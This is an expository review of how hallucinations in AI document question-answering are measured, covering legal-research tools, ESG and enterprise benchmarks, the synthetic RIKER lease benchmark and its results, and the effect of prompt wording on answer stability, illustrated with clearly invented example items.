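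The clinical study *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* compared a model's reviews of 213 prescriptions with and without information from the drugs' package inserts. Without the inserts, 42 reviews (19.7%) contained a hallucination, and with them, 10 did (4.7%). The paired runs also showed that the hallucination appeared only without the inserts for 33 prescriptions, only with them for one, and both times for nine. Those nine are the most useful to examine because giving the model the information did not prevent the hallucination. Eight of the ten errors that occurred with the inserts concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs, so changing how the model handles combinations would probably help more than adding documents.

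*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* found a similar effect with a German guideline on oral and maxillofacial surgery. Retrieving the guideline cut hallucinations from 42% to 4%, though an automated judge did the scoring.

The legal tools were closed commercial products, so Magesh and colleagues could not supply their own passages. They compared each hallucinated response with the documents the tool displayed and inferred what had contributed to the error. An error could have several causes.

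| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, overruled and so on) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |

These judgements were made from outside the systems, so they are less certain than results from paired runs, but they suggest that the products need different repairs. LexisNexis had most to gain from better search. Westlaw often found relevant cases but misreported them, sometimes stating the opposite of what the court had decided.

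### What domain tests have found

Several research teams have built tests along these lines, though most used public documents from one field rather than a single organisation's files.

| Test | Questions and documents | Who labelled | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | 202 legal queries to three commercial tools | Legal experts | 17% to 33% of responses |
| Martinon and colleagues | 121 questions on 300 documents from one company | Three annotators in turn | 12% to 20% of sentences |
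| ESG-Bench | 270 questions on 94 sustainability reports | Two annotators, with a third for disputes | 15.6% of answers |
| Das and colleagues | 142 expert questions on two laws | Automated pipeline | 4% to 42% of answers |

The similar-looking figures in the first three rows measure different things. The legal study counts a response as hallucinated if it is wrong about the law or cites a source that does not support it. A tool that faithfully reported an overruled case would therefore fail the legal study's test but pass a strict grounding test. The rate for Alban is per sentence, and the errors were spread across almost all of its answers, so an employee of the fund would have encountered a hallucination in far more than 20% of answers.

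The legal study is now mainly of historical interest, since the team ran its queries between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. At the time, suppliers were advertising that their tools avoided hallucinations, and the study showed that they did not. It also shows why abstentions should be reported alongside the hallucination rate. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on about 17% of queries. But Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete response, either a refusal or an answer without sources, to 62% of queries, and almost half of its remaining responses contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

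Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and said their rates were not estimates for lawyers' everyday queries. Vals AI came closer to everyday work by asking law firms for 200 typical research questions with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them, and the four AI products were 78% to 81% accurate. An answer could lose marks for leaving something out, so the shortfall of about 20% is not a hallucination rate. The trade article *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were missing, so the results don't update the earlier figures either. Suppliers could also withdraw before publication, which may make the field as a whole look more accurate than it is.

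In ESG-Bench, annotators found that 15.6% of GPT-4o's answers were hallucinated and 34.8% were incomplete, so a test for hallucination alone would miss the more common failure. A reader who asks for a company's emissions and gets only half of them may be no better off than one who gets an invented total. Martinon and colleagues left partial answers out of their test because judging them takes specialised business knowledge, so their results don't cover a failure they considered serious.

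### EY's account of its own practice

Few companies publish their internal tests, but the accounting and consulting firm EY has at least published its approach, in *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization* (Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, January 2026). Three of the four authors lead AI risk assessment in EY's client technology group. Shoeibi and colleagues recommend that teams base every high-stakes use on version-controlled documents and start red-team testing, in which people try to provoke failures, within 90 days. They recommend adding continuous evaluation and independent review within a year.

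The paper also proposes different limits for different kinds of work: fewer than one unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs in audit, up to five in tax and up to ten in consulting. This applies the custom-test argument about stakes, since the same error rate could be acceptable in a consultant's draft but not in an audit. The paper calls these limits "hypothetical" and gives no test results, so it is evidence only of what EY's specialists think a firm should do and doesn't establish how often EY's systems hallucinate. The audit limit is far below any rate in the table above, and a test of a few hundred questions could not confirm that a system met it.

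### Cost, size and who writes the test

Custom tests take a lot of work. Suppose a company wants 200 questions, each question takes half an hour to prepare, and two experts each need ten minutes to label an answer. That is 100 hours of preparation and about 67 hours of labelling, or roughly a month of one person's time. Magesh and colleagues, who labelled everything by hand, describe the work as expensive and slow. But most of the preparation is done only once. When a supplier releases a new model, the company repeats the labelling but keeps the questions, apart from those that a change of policy has made obsolete. It can also start with the 50 questions where a wrong answer would do the most damage.

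A test of 200 questions gives an imprecise rate. If 10 of the answers are ungrounded, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. That range is too wide for choosing between two good systems, but the test can still reveal that an assistant fails on a third of questions about sick pay. A public benchmark with thousands of questions would give a narrower range, but it would measure performance on someone else's documents, which is less useful to most deployers.

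A more serious problem is that the people best placed to write the questions often know the system well. They tend to use the documents' own vocabulary, which makes the search easier, and they may avoid topics where they know the assistant struggles. They may also label answers generously, a risk in Alban's case because all three annotators co-wrote the study. Taking questions from logs removes much of this bias in the questions. For the rest, a company can borrow from the legal studies. Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their questions before running them, so they could not quietly drop the ones that gave inconvenient results. Vals AI hid the questions from suppliers and the products' names from graders. An internal team can take both precautions at almost no cost.

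Even a careful internal test can be easier than real work. The fund's analysts may face more than 100,000 documents in one deal, but the test of Alban used 300, so there were far fewer wrong passages for the search to return.

### Questions written by a model

The cheapest way to build such a test is to have a language model write the questions. *THaMES* (Liang, Arun and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does this for any collection of documents. It divides the text into passages and samples them at random, favouring those it has used least. A passage already used *c* times has a weight of 1/(*c* + 1), and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight. If the tool has used three passages 0, 1 and 3 times, their weights are 1, ½ and ¼, so their chances are 57%, 29% and 14%. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then writes simple questions with answers. It rewrites some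 of them to require reasoning, combine several passages or include a distracting detail. The researchers used the tool to produce 2,100 questions from news articles, academic papers and Wikipedia.

The instructions to the model limit what this approach can test. Each question must have a single clear answer in the supplied passage, so the tool produces no unanswerable probes. Each question must also name everything in full, because the tool is designed to test a model that won't see the passage. An employee types "do they all carry over", but a generated question would be closer to "How many days of unused annual leave may employees carry over under the 2026 leave policy?" That question uses the policy's own terms, so a keyword search would find the right section immediately. The generated test would miss the search failures that the employee's question might cause.

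Shoeibi and colleagues make the same objection. They write that model-generated questions do not cover the range of questions people ask, and that scores based on them are often inflated, though they do not name the studies they rely on. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini limits the quality of their questions, and they leave human checks to future work.

Defenders can fairly reply that the rewritten questions already go beyond single passages, and that a tool can cover policies nobody has asked about yet. The company can also easily add the missing probes, which are questions the documents can't answer, by generating a question and then deleting its passage and any duplicates from the frozen store. People can review the rest, as they did for ESG-Bench, where some of the questions came from ChatGPT and experts removed the redundant ones and reworded the ambiguous ones. The safest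 course is to mark which questions a model wrote and score them separately. If the assistant does much better on those than on questions from the logs, the generated set is too easy, and the company should use it only to find gaps in coverage.

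## The case for synthetic documents with known facts

The tests described so far all need a person or a model to work out what a document supports. A tester can avoid most of this work by making up the facts first and then producing documents that contain them. If the tester has decided that a lease costs $4,200 a month, software can mark an answer by comparing it with that number, without a person or a model having to read the lease.

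The tester also knows what the documents leave out, so nobody has to check that an unanswerable question has no answer. If the test leaks, the tester can easily replace it, because new names, dates and amounts produce documents that no model has seen in training.

These savings allow much larger tests. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced a test of this kind, RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating). The main experiment collected about 133,000 answers from 33 models, far more than a small team could check by hand.

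### How RIKER builds a test

Before any documents exist, the software uses lists of invented people, companies and addresses to fill a database with facts about leases. The database records who rents which property from whom, at what price and between which dates, and which optional clauses each lease has or lacks.

The shared lists keep the documents consistent with one another. If the software invented each document separately, two reviews from the same department might name different managers, and a question such as "which manager wrote the most reviews this quarter?" would have no sensible answer. In RIKER, the agent who closes a lease can also write a field report about the tenant and be the subject of a staff review.

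The software then fills in templates from the database to produce commercial leases, agents' field reports and staff reviews. The templates vary in tone from formal to casual, in section order and in standard wording. No language model is involved, so none can add facts that are missing from the database. *OrgForge* (2026), which describes a different simulated company, warns that when language models write the documents, their hallucinations create contradictions between documents and corrupt the test.

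The collections in Roig's first study ranged from 110 documents and about 32,000 tokens to 637 documents and about 200,000 tokens (very roughly 150,000 words). The model receives the whole collection in its prompt, so RIKER measures the model alone, with no search step.

The questions come in twelve levels.

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stated fact | The monthly rent |
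| 2 | A small inference | The length of a lease, from its dates |
| 3 | A fact from an optional section | The pet deposit |
| 4 | Several conditions at once | The agent for one landlord's lease with one tenant from a given date |
| 5 | Counting across documents | How many leases a landlord has |
| 6 | A sum or average | The total rent across all leases |
| 7 | A comparison | Which of two landlords has more leases |
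| 8 | A complete list | All of a landlord's tenants |
| 9 | Several steps | The end date of a landlord's latest lease |
| 10 | Reasoning about time | How many leases were active in one quarter |
| 11 | Noticing that a party does not exist | The rent on a lease between two absent companies |
| 12 | Noticing that a detail is missing | The termination fee in a lease that sets none |

Levels 11 and 12 are the unanswerable probes. For level 11, the software picks unused names from its lists, so they look as plausible as the real ones. Any specific answer must therefore be invented.

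Each question comes with its correct answer and a rule for comparing replies with it. Names must match exactly, numbers may differ in format, and lists may be in any order. The question also specifies the reply format, for example only a number, or the answer after the words "Final answer". The same reply therefore always gets the same score.

### One lease, from database row to score

Suppose the database contains this invented lease.

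| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Landlord | Harrow Estates |
| Tenant | Bluefin Catering |
| Agent | Dana Whitlock |
| Dates | 1 March 2024 to 28 February 2027 |
| Monthly rent | $4,200 |
| Early termination fee | None |

A formal template might turn the rent into "Bluefin Catering shall pay Harrow Estates the sum of $4,200 on the first day of each month." A casual one might produce "Rent is $4,200 a month, due on the 1st." Because the last field is empty, the software leaves out the section on early termination. Whitlock's name also appears in a field report about Bluefin and in her own staff review.

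The software can now generate questions and score a model's replies.

| Level | Question | Key | Model's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is Bluefin Catering's monthly rent? | 4,200 | "Final answer: $4,200.00" | Right |
| 2 | How many months does its lease run? | 36 | "Final answer: 36" | Right |
| 5 | How many leases does Harrow Estates have? | 3 | "Final answer: 2" | Wrong |
| 11 | What rent does Orrin Bakery pay Castlemere Holdings? | Unknown | "Final answer: $3,900" | Fabrication |
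| 12 | What is the early termination fee in Bluefin's lease? | N/A | "Final answer: two months' rent" | Fabrication |

An employee would probably find the last error the hardest to notice, because many leases do have such a fee.

Roig uses "grounding" to mean accuracy on levels 1 to 4, which ask answerable questions about single documents, although "N/A" can also be the right answer at level 3. This measure does not establish that a reply is free of unsupported claims. Roig calculates the fabrication rate from levels 11 and 12, and reports levels 5 to 10 separately because a wrong total may come from a missed document or bad arithmetic rather than fabrication.

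### The March 2026 study

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied RIKER to 35 open-weight models. Roig tested all 35 at a context length of 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000. Each model was run at four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1), and each configuration was run eight times. The models processed 172 billion tokens in all, more than 99% of them input.

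The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that a selection of the models achieved at any temperature and on any hardware.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | Not tested |
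| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

The median model fabricated on about a quarter of the probes at 32,000 tokens. Model size was a poor predictor of fabrication. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the Llama models, did much worse than Qwen3 Next, which has about a fifth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

No model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but of the five models below 10% at 128,000 tokens, Roig could test only Qwen3 Next at 200,000, because the others did not support such long prompts. The collapse of GLM 4.6 is more informative because it is a change within one model. A company that tested GLM 4.6 only on a short prompt would have had no warning of it.

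Longer prompts in RIKER also contain more documents. In the first study, the number of leases rose from 10 at 32,000 tokens to 60 at 200,000, so the extra errors could come from the model confusing similar leases rather than from length itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) offers some evidence that length matters too. It tested five open and closed models on mathematics, question-answering and coding tasks with distracting text inserted between the evidence and the question. Their accuracy fell substantially, even though they could still reproduce all the evidence word for word.

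The most useful finding for a buyer is that a model can answer questions accurately from a document and still fabricate answers when it should abstain. At the settings that gave the best overall accuracy at 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 89.95% of answerable single-document questions but fabricated answers to 53.04% of probes. GLM 4.5 Air correctly answered 91.07% and fabricated answers to 5.75% of probes. Without the probes, the two models would have scored nearly the same.

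Roig chose the settings behind all these rates after seeing the results, reporting each model at the temperature and hardware that gave its best score on the same questions. The lowest of several noisy measurements is partly luck, and a company has to choose its settings before its staff ask anything. GLM 4.5's fabrication rate was 1.19% at its lowest but 1.88% at the setting with the highest overall accuracy. Roig acknowledges that practitioners are unlikely to know the best setting in advance.

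The study also left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which many companies use. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses and has an interest in showing the need for careful testing. Roig promised to release the documents, questions and raw answers, which would let outsiders check the scoring.

### Temperature and hardware

Many developers set the temperature to 0, hoping to reduce hallucinations. Roig compared the four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, but one of the three higher temperatures produced the least fabrication in 53%. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

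That conclusion is too strong, because 0 was competing against three other settings. If temperature had made no difference, 0 would have won about a quarter of the time by chance, but it won 47% of the time. A company that had to choose one temperature without testing could still reasonably choose 0 if fabrication were its only concern. Temperature also had little effect on overall accuracy, which typically differed by about two points between a model's best and worst temperatures at 32,000 tokens, while more than 70 points separated the best model from the worst.

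The stronger argument against temperature 0 is that some models get stuck repeating themselves at that setting. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the output limit in 14.05% of replies at temperature 0 and 2.05% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the share fell from 2.59% to 0.05%. Roig explains that a model at temperature 0 always picks the likeliest next token, so once repetition becomes likely, it continues. But raising the temperature can also reduce accuracy. In the first study, moving GLM 4.6 from 0.4 to 1 at 200,000 tokens cut endless replies from 184 to 4 but lowered accuracy from 37% to 27%.

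Hardware made little difference to overall accuracy, which differed by less than one point between Nvidia and AMD chips across seven models. Fabrication rates differed by up to 2.58 points, but two identical Nvidia servers also differed by 2.38 points on the same model. Only DeepSeek V3.1 showed a large gap, fabricating on 14.38% of probes on the AMD servers and 6.35% on the Nvidia ones. Roig suspects this was because the AMD servers used an older version of vLLM, the program that ran the models. If so, a company should repeat its test after a software update, even if the model stays the same.

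### Closed models and reasoning

*Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) extended the results to 91 model versions, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The report comes from Signal65, an analyst firm that had supplied servers for Roig's work. Signal65 describes the research as commissioned and part of a collaboration with Kamiwaza, so it is not an independent replication.

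Lewis gives accuracy on the probes, and the fabrication rates below are the remainder.

| Model | Reasoning | Right on answerable single-document questions, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | On | 99.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 97.1% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 98.4% | 15.9% | Not tested |
| Nemotron 3 Super | On | 94.6% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
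| Nemotron 3 Super | Off | 92.5% | 69.9% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | On | 99.7% | 28.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Off | 99.1% | 14.4% | 15.2% |

The 10% floor on fabrication rates in March no longer held by June. A third of the 54 versions that Lewis tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated on fewer than 10% of probes, and the best on fewer than 1%. Lewis tested no Claude or Gemini model, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so these figures don't cover the systems a company is most likely to consider today.

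Reasoning made the largest difference. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super invented answers to most probes with reasoning off and to almost none with it on, although its accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. A company that turned reasoning off to save money could therefore lose much of its protection against fabrication without seeing any change on ordinary questions. Qwen3.6 27B, however, fabricated twice as often with reasoning on, even though in that mode it was the most accurate of all 91 versions on single-document questions. Roig found a less extreme split between accuracy and fabrication in the older Llama 3.1 70B.

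On questions that combine documents, average accuracy still fell by about 26% as prompts grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, compared with about 10% on the probes. No version stayed above 95%. A company whose staff ask for totals across hundreds of contracts should therefore expect more wrong totals than invented fees.

### Whether a fresh set gives the same score

A renewable test is useful only if the new version is as hard as the old one. In the first study, Roig generated four collections of 128,000 tokens with the same settings but different names, dates and amounts, and ran four models on each. Overall accuracy varied by 1.5 points for the two best models, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 4.5, by 2.5 points for Qwen3 Coder 480B, and by 6.1 points for the weakest, Granite 4 Small.

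These results support Roig's claim that the scores do not depend on particular names or documents, at least for good models. They don't reliably rank models with similar scores, since DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 4.5 swapped places from one collection to another and had equal averages.

Fabrication rates were less steady. Roig also wrote four sets of questions about the same documents, each with 150 probes, and ran ten models on all four. Most of the rates varied by less than four points, but Qwen3 235B's ranged from 11.2% to 18.5%. On the first set it fabricated much less than DeepSeek V3.1, and on the second it fabricated slightly more. (Roig's main experiment had only about 11 probes in its smallest set, and some of the rates from it were misleading.)

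This stability is evidence of reliability, not validity. All four collections came from the same templates, so if the templates make the task too easy, every new collection will be too easy by about the same amount.

### Tidy leases and real files

The main objection is that no company's files are as orderly as synthetic documents. A real lease may be a crooked scan with a handwritten change to the rent, followed two years later by an email that changes it again. Roig acknowledges that RIKER's documents lack scanning errors, inconsistent formatting, specialist jargon and contradictions between sources. Without such contradictions, RIKER could not have revealed the mix-up between the two holiday policies.

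Roig correctly replies that a tester can build such faults into the generator. A database even makes it easy to record which of two rents is in force. But the tester has to study the real files to learn which faults matter, because a company that has never noticed its duplicate policies, for example, won't think to simulate them.

Another objection is that only the final answer is scored. If a model explained that the rent was $4,200 "and rises by 3% each year", and then gave the right number, it would pass even though it had invented the increase. An assistant that writes paragraphs has many more chances to add such details. GPT-5's results suggest how much this could matter. With medium reasoning, it fabricated on 1.3% of RIKER's probes at 32,000 tokens, whereas 30.4% of its long answers failed on FACTS Grounding, even though the documents there were mostly much shorter. The two tests differ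 in other ways, including their use of judges, but a buyer could infer little about the second figure from the first.

Defenders can argue that short answers are worth testing because nobody can dispute their scores. Scoring against an answer key also avoids the labelling errors of AI judges, though it can introduce a smaller error. If the scoring rule did not treat "the lease does not provide for one" as equivalent to "N/A", it would count that correct abstention as a fabrication every time.

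Roig says that a good score on the test does not guarantee good performance on real documents, but that a system that can't extract known facts from synthetic documents "will fail on real documents". The second claim is too strong for some uses. A model that fails when it receives 637 documents at once might still work well in a RAG system that gives it five passages. A failure at 200,000 tokens is a reason to keep prompts short, but it is a reason to reject the model only if the company will use prompts that long.

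### Comparisons with real documents

Neither Roig nor Lewis checked whether RIKER's ranking of models matches a ranking on real company files. The closest evidence comes from simpler synthetic tests of long prompts. In the best-known test, needle in a haystack, the tester hides one odd sentence in a long text and asks the model about it.

*HELMET* (2024) compared the rankings of 35 models on synthetic and real-world tasks, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the real-world tasks, but the harder synthetic tasks, which surround the target with similar distractors, correlated better than the others. This is mildly encouraging for RIKER because its leases all resemble one another.

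Easy tests also stop being useful as models improve. *CoPE* (2026) studies ways to extend the length of text that models can handle. It reports near-perfect scores for every method on two easy tests at up to 64,000 tokens, despite large differences on real tasks. RIKER's probes may also be becoming too easy, since the best models now miss fewer than 1% of them. A generator can produce harder probes quickly, but it would have to change the type of question as well as the names.

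Both studies measured how well models find and use information in long texts, rather than how often they invent it, so it is still unclear how closely fabrication on synthetic probes matches fabrication on real files. A company could run a small test by writing 100 probes about its real leases, running the same models on those probes and on RIKER, and comparing the two rankings.

### Other ways to know the answers in advance

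Some researchers accept less certainty about the facts in return for more natural documents. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) uses a language model to write a whole company's internal documents, including chat threads. The threads are still unrealistically focused, whereas real colleagues wander off the subject and misunderstand one another. The researchers call their reference answers "revisable hypotheses" that they expect to correct as more systems are tested. This gives up part of the advantage of writing the facts first, since a correct answer may now be marked wrong because of an error in the key.

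*WinSyn* (2026) keeps a hidden record of events in a simulated workplace and gives the system being tested only the resulting documents. The answer is often spread across several of them. For example, a decision might begin in a meeting and change in a later message. Some scenarios start from real public technical documents, which should make the content less generic than template-generated text.

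A tester can also start from a real document and change its facts. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) does this to produce training material, on the grounds that generated documents are logically simpler and more alike than real ones. To make a test the same way, a property company could take a real lease, with its odd clauses and cross-references, and change the rent from $3,750 to $4,200. The new figure would be a known fact in a realistic document, and a model that had seen the original could not answer correctly from memory. But if the lease also states the annual total or a deposit of two months' rent, the tester has to change those as well, or the test will contain an unintended contradiction.

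Many companies may not need synthetic documents. A property firm that keeps its rents and lease end dates in a database already has an answer key for its real leases. It can generate RIKER's questions from that database and ask them about the real files. The key will contain some mistakes because people typed it in, so someone should check by hand any answers that don't match it. But checking 30 disputed answers is much less work than labelling 1,000, and it will also uncover some errors in the company's records.

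## Testing one deployed prompt or many prompt variants

A tester has to choose the system prompt and the questions that accompany the documents. The company writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question, and it stays the same until someone edits it. Employees write the questions, and two people with the same problem rarely word it the same way. A test with one wording per question can't show whether the assistant would give a different answer to a colleague with the same problem.

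Some practitioners test only the prompt they will deploy. Others average results over many plausible prompts, or search for the worst one. These approaches conflict less than they seem to, because the company controls the system prompt but not how employees word their requests.

### Seven ways to change one question

The examples below start from the holiday question used earlier, "got 8 days left, do they all carry over to next year?" The current policy allows five days to carry over.

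| What changes | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Employee | "I have eight days of leave left. Can I take all of them next year?" |
| User tone | Employee | "third time asking!! do my 8 days carry over or not" |
| False premise | Employee | "Since all 8 of my days carry over, when do they expire?" |
| Earlier turns | Employee and assistant | The employee asks about the 2025 rules, then types "and do my 8 carry over now?" |
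| Format | Company | The label before the question changes from "Question:" to "QUESTION -" |
| Strictness of instructions | Company | "Use these passages" becomes "Answer only from these passages, and say so if the answer is missing" |
| Order of passages | Search software | The 2025 policy comes before the 2026 policy instead of after it |

A paraphrase or a change in tone, format or passage order should not change the answer. If the assistant says five days under one wording and eight under another, at least one reply is wrong. A question with a false premise needs its own entry in the answer key, because a good reply has to correct the employee as well as give the expiry date. Earlier turns can change what a question refers to, so the key has to cover the whole conversation.

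Variation in strictness needs separate treatment because a stricter instruction makes a different assistant. The company should compare the strict and lax versions and keep the better one, rather than average their results, because the average wouldn't describe how either version behaves.

That comparison can go wrong if the company writes each instruction only once. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) avoids this by crossing eight kinds of system prompt with three levels of clarity and using three paraphrases of each combination, for 72 prompts in all. A company could write three wordings each of its strict and lax instructions. If results vary as much among the three strict wordings as they do between strict and lax, the company has little evidence that strictness helps.

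### Three views and what each one estimates

The argument for testing only the deployed prompt is that a hallucination rate averaged over prompts the company has rejected does not describe any assistant in use. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) criticise single-prompt tests in *State of What Art?*, but they accept part of this argument. They advise developers who put users' input into a fixed template to find the best template for each model, then confirm the choice on fresh questions.

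Leaving out the deployed system prompt can also distort the result. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines unwanted behaviours that models learn from patterns in their training data. It found that Claude models failed much less often when tested with Anthropic's published system prompts. These failures were not grounding errors, but a company that tests a model without its deployed system prompt could easily misjudge its own assistant in the same way.

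Averaging over prompt variants suits the part of the prompt that the company can't control. Staff will phrase a question in dozens of ways, and the company wants to know how often they will get a bad answer overall. A model supplier also has reason to average over system prompts, because it doesn't know which ones its customers will write.

If thousands of employees use an assistant, some will phrase a question about parental leave in a way that it handles badly, and good answers to their colleagues do not help them. This is one reason to measure performance on the worst prompt. Another is that a wrong answer to a realistic question is a defect the company can fix, however rare the wording. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested ten paraphrases of each request and recorded the worst result as well as the average. Larger models had better averages but were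 no more robust.

Suppose a company has settled on its system prompt, and its logs contain three styles of question.

| Style of question | Share of questions | Hallucination rate (per answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Short and informal | 80% | 5% |
| Full sentences | 15% | 4% |
| False premise | 5% | 30% |

A test written entirely in full sentences would give 4%. Staff as a whole would experience a rate of 0.80 × 5% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.1%. Weighting each style equally would give 13%, and the worst style has a rate of 30%. The company needs the 6.1% to estimate how many bad answers to expect and the 30% to decide what to repair. The 13% is the least useful because it depends on which styles the tester happened to include.

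### How multi-prompt testing began

An early study of the problem, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), compared prompt formats that differed only in the capitals, spacing and punctuation around labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest gap found for Llama 2 13B was 76 points. A format that suited one model did not reliably suit another, so comparing models on a single format can favour one of them by accident.

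Mizrahi and colleagues tested how the wording of instructions affects performance, using 20 models and 39 tasks. In tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered accuracy by 28 points on average for one version of Google's Flan-T5 and raised it by 46 for a larger version. One model ranked first on a task with one instruction and ninth with a paraphrase of that instruction.

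Running every prompt on every question is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which tries each prompt on a few questions and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, the chance that prompt *i* produces a right answer to question *j* is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

where θᵢ is how well the prompt works and βⱼ is how hard the question is. On a large multiple-choice exam, the method estimated the range of scores over 100 prompts for the cost of running two in full. Polo and colleagues treat the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as the experience of a user who is unfamiliar with prompting.

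PromptEval estimates how well each prompt does overall. Two prompts that fail on completely different questions can have the same θ, so a company could see a narrow range of scores and miss that individual answers change from prompt to prompt.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that rigid scoring caused much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. A script that looks for an exact phrase gives no credit for a synonym, so a prompt that encourages synonyms seems to make the model worse. On a science exam, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% across 12 prompts under the usual automatic scoring. When a judge model accepted equivalent answers, the standard deviation across prompts was half a percentage point.

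This is a good reason to distrust the largest early figures. But Hua and colleagues also had people label answers to 50 questions from each of six test sets, and for 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some prompts and wrong under others. The share was 34% for GPT-4.1-mini on NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories and is the closest of the six to document work. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence of stability, which is fair for the averages, but an employee gets a single answer, and whether it is right can depend on the prompt.

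### A level average that hides changing answers

The invented results below show how an average can be stable even when the answers are not. An assistant receives five questions about holiday, each worded in four ways, A to D. A cross marks an ungrounded answer.

| Question | Right answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many days carry over? | 5 | 5 | 8 ✗ | 10 ✗ | 5 |
| When do they expire? | 31 March | 31 March | 31 March | 31 March | 31 March |
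| What is the approval deadline? | 15 December | 31 December ✗ | 15 December | 15 December | 15 December |
| Is there pay for unused days? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes ✗ |
| Do part-time staff have another limit? | Not stated | No ✗ | No ✗ | No ✗ | No ✗ |
| Hallucination rate (per answer) | | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The usual measures give very different impressions of this assistant.

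| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average hallucination rate over the prompts | 40% |
| Spread | The highest rate minus the lowest | 0 points |
| Worst prompt | The highest rate under any one prompt | 40% |
| Worst case per question | The share of questions with an ungrounded answer under at least one prompt | 80% |
| Ambiguity | The share of questions whose answer changes between at least two prompts | 60% |
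| Self-consistency | For one question, the chance that two prompts picked at random give the same answer | 17% to 100% |

To calculate self-consistency, the tester compares the four prompts' answers in pairs, which gives six pairs for each question. On the number of days, only A and D agree, so self-consistency is 1 in 6, or 17%. On the approval deadline, B, C and D agree, which makes three pairs out of six, or 50%. The expiry date and the part-time question both score 100%.

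Three of this assistant's five answers depend on how the employee asks, but a supplier who reported only the mean and the spread could call it perfectly stable. "Worst case" can also mean two different figures: 40% if the same prompt must be used for the whole test, or 80% if each question can have its own worst wording.

A consistent answer can still be wrong, as with the part-time question. An employee who doubted that answer and rephrased the question would get the same invented answer again and might trust it more.

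Ambiguity also rises as the tester adds variants. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of giving an answer other than the usual one, about 10% of questions would be ambiguous with two wordings and 64% with twenty. Ambiguity figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of variants. Self-consistency does not rise or fall in this way as variants are added.

### Stable scores on a medical test

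*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found the same pattern in 16 open models on eight tests of factual knowledge. Its most striking result comes from Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions.

| Model on Med-HALT | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 34.84% | 0.42 points | 60.54% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.55% | 0.23 points | 31.03% |

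Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy hardly moved over 20 prompts, but its answer changed at least once on 60.54% of the questions. The prompts differed only in the order of the answer options, which should make no difference to anyone who knows the answer. The two models have almost the same accuracy, but one of them changed its answers about twice as often, which a buyer who saw only the accuracy column would not know.

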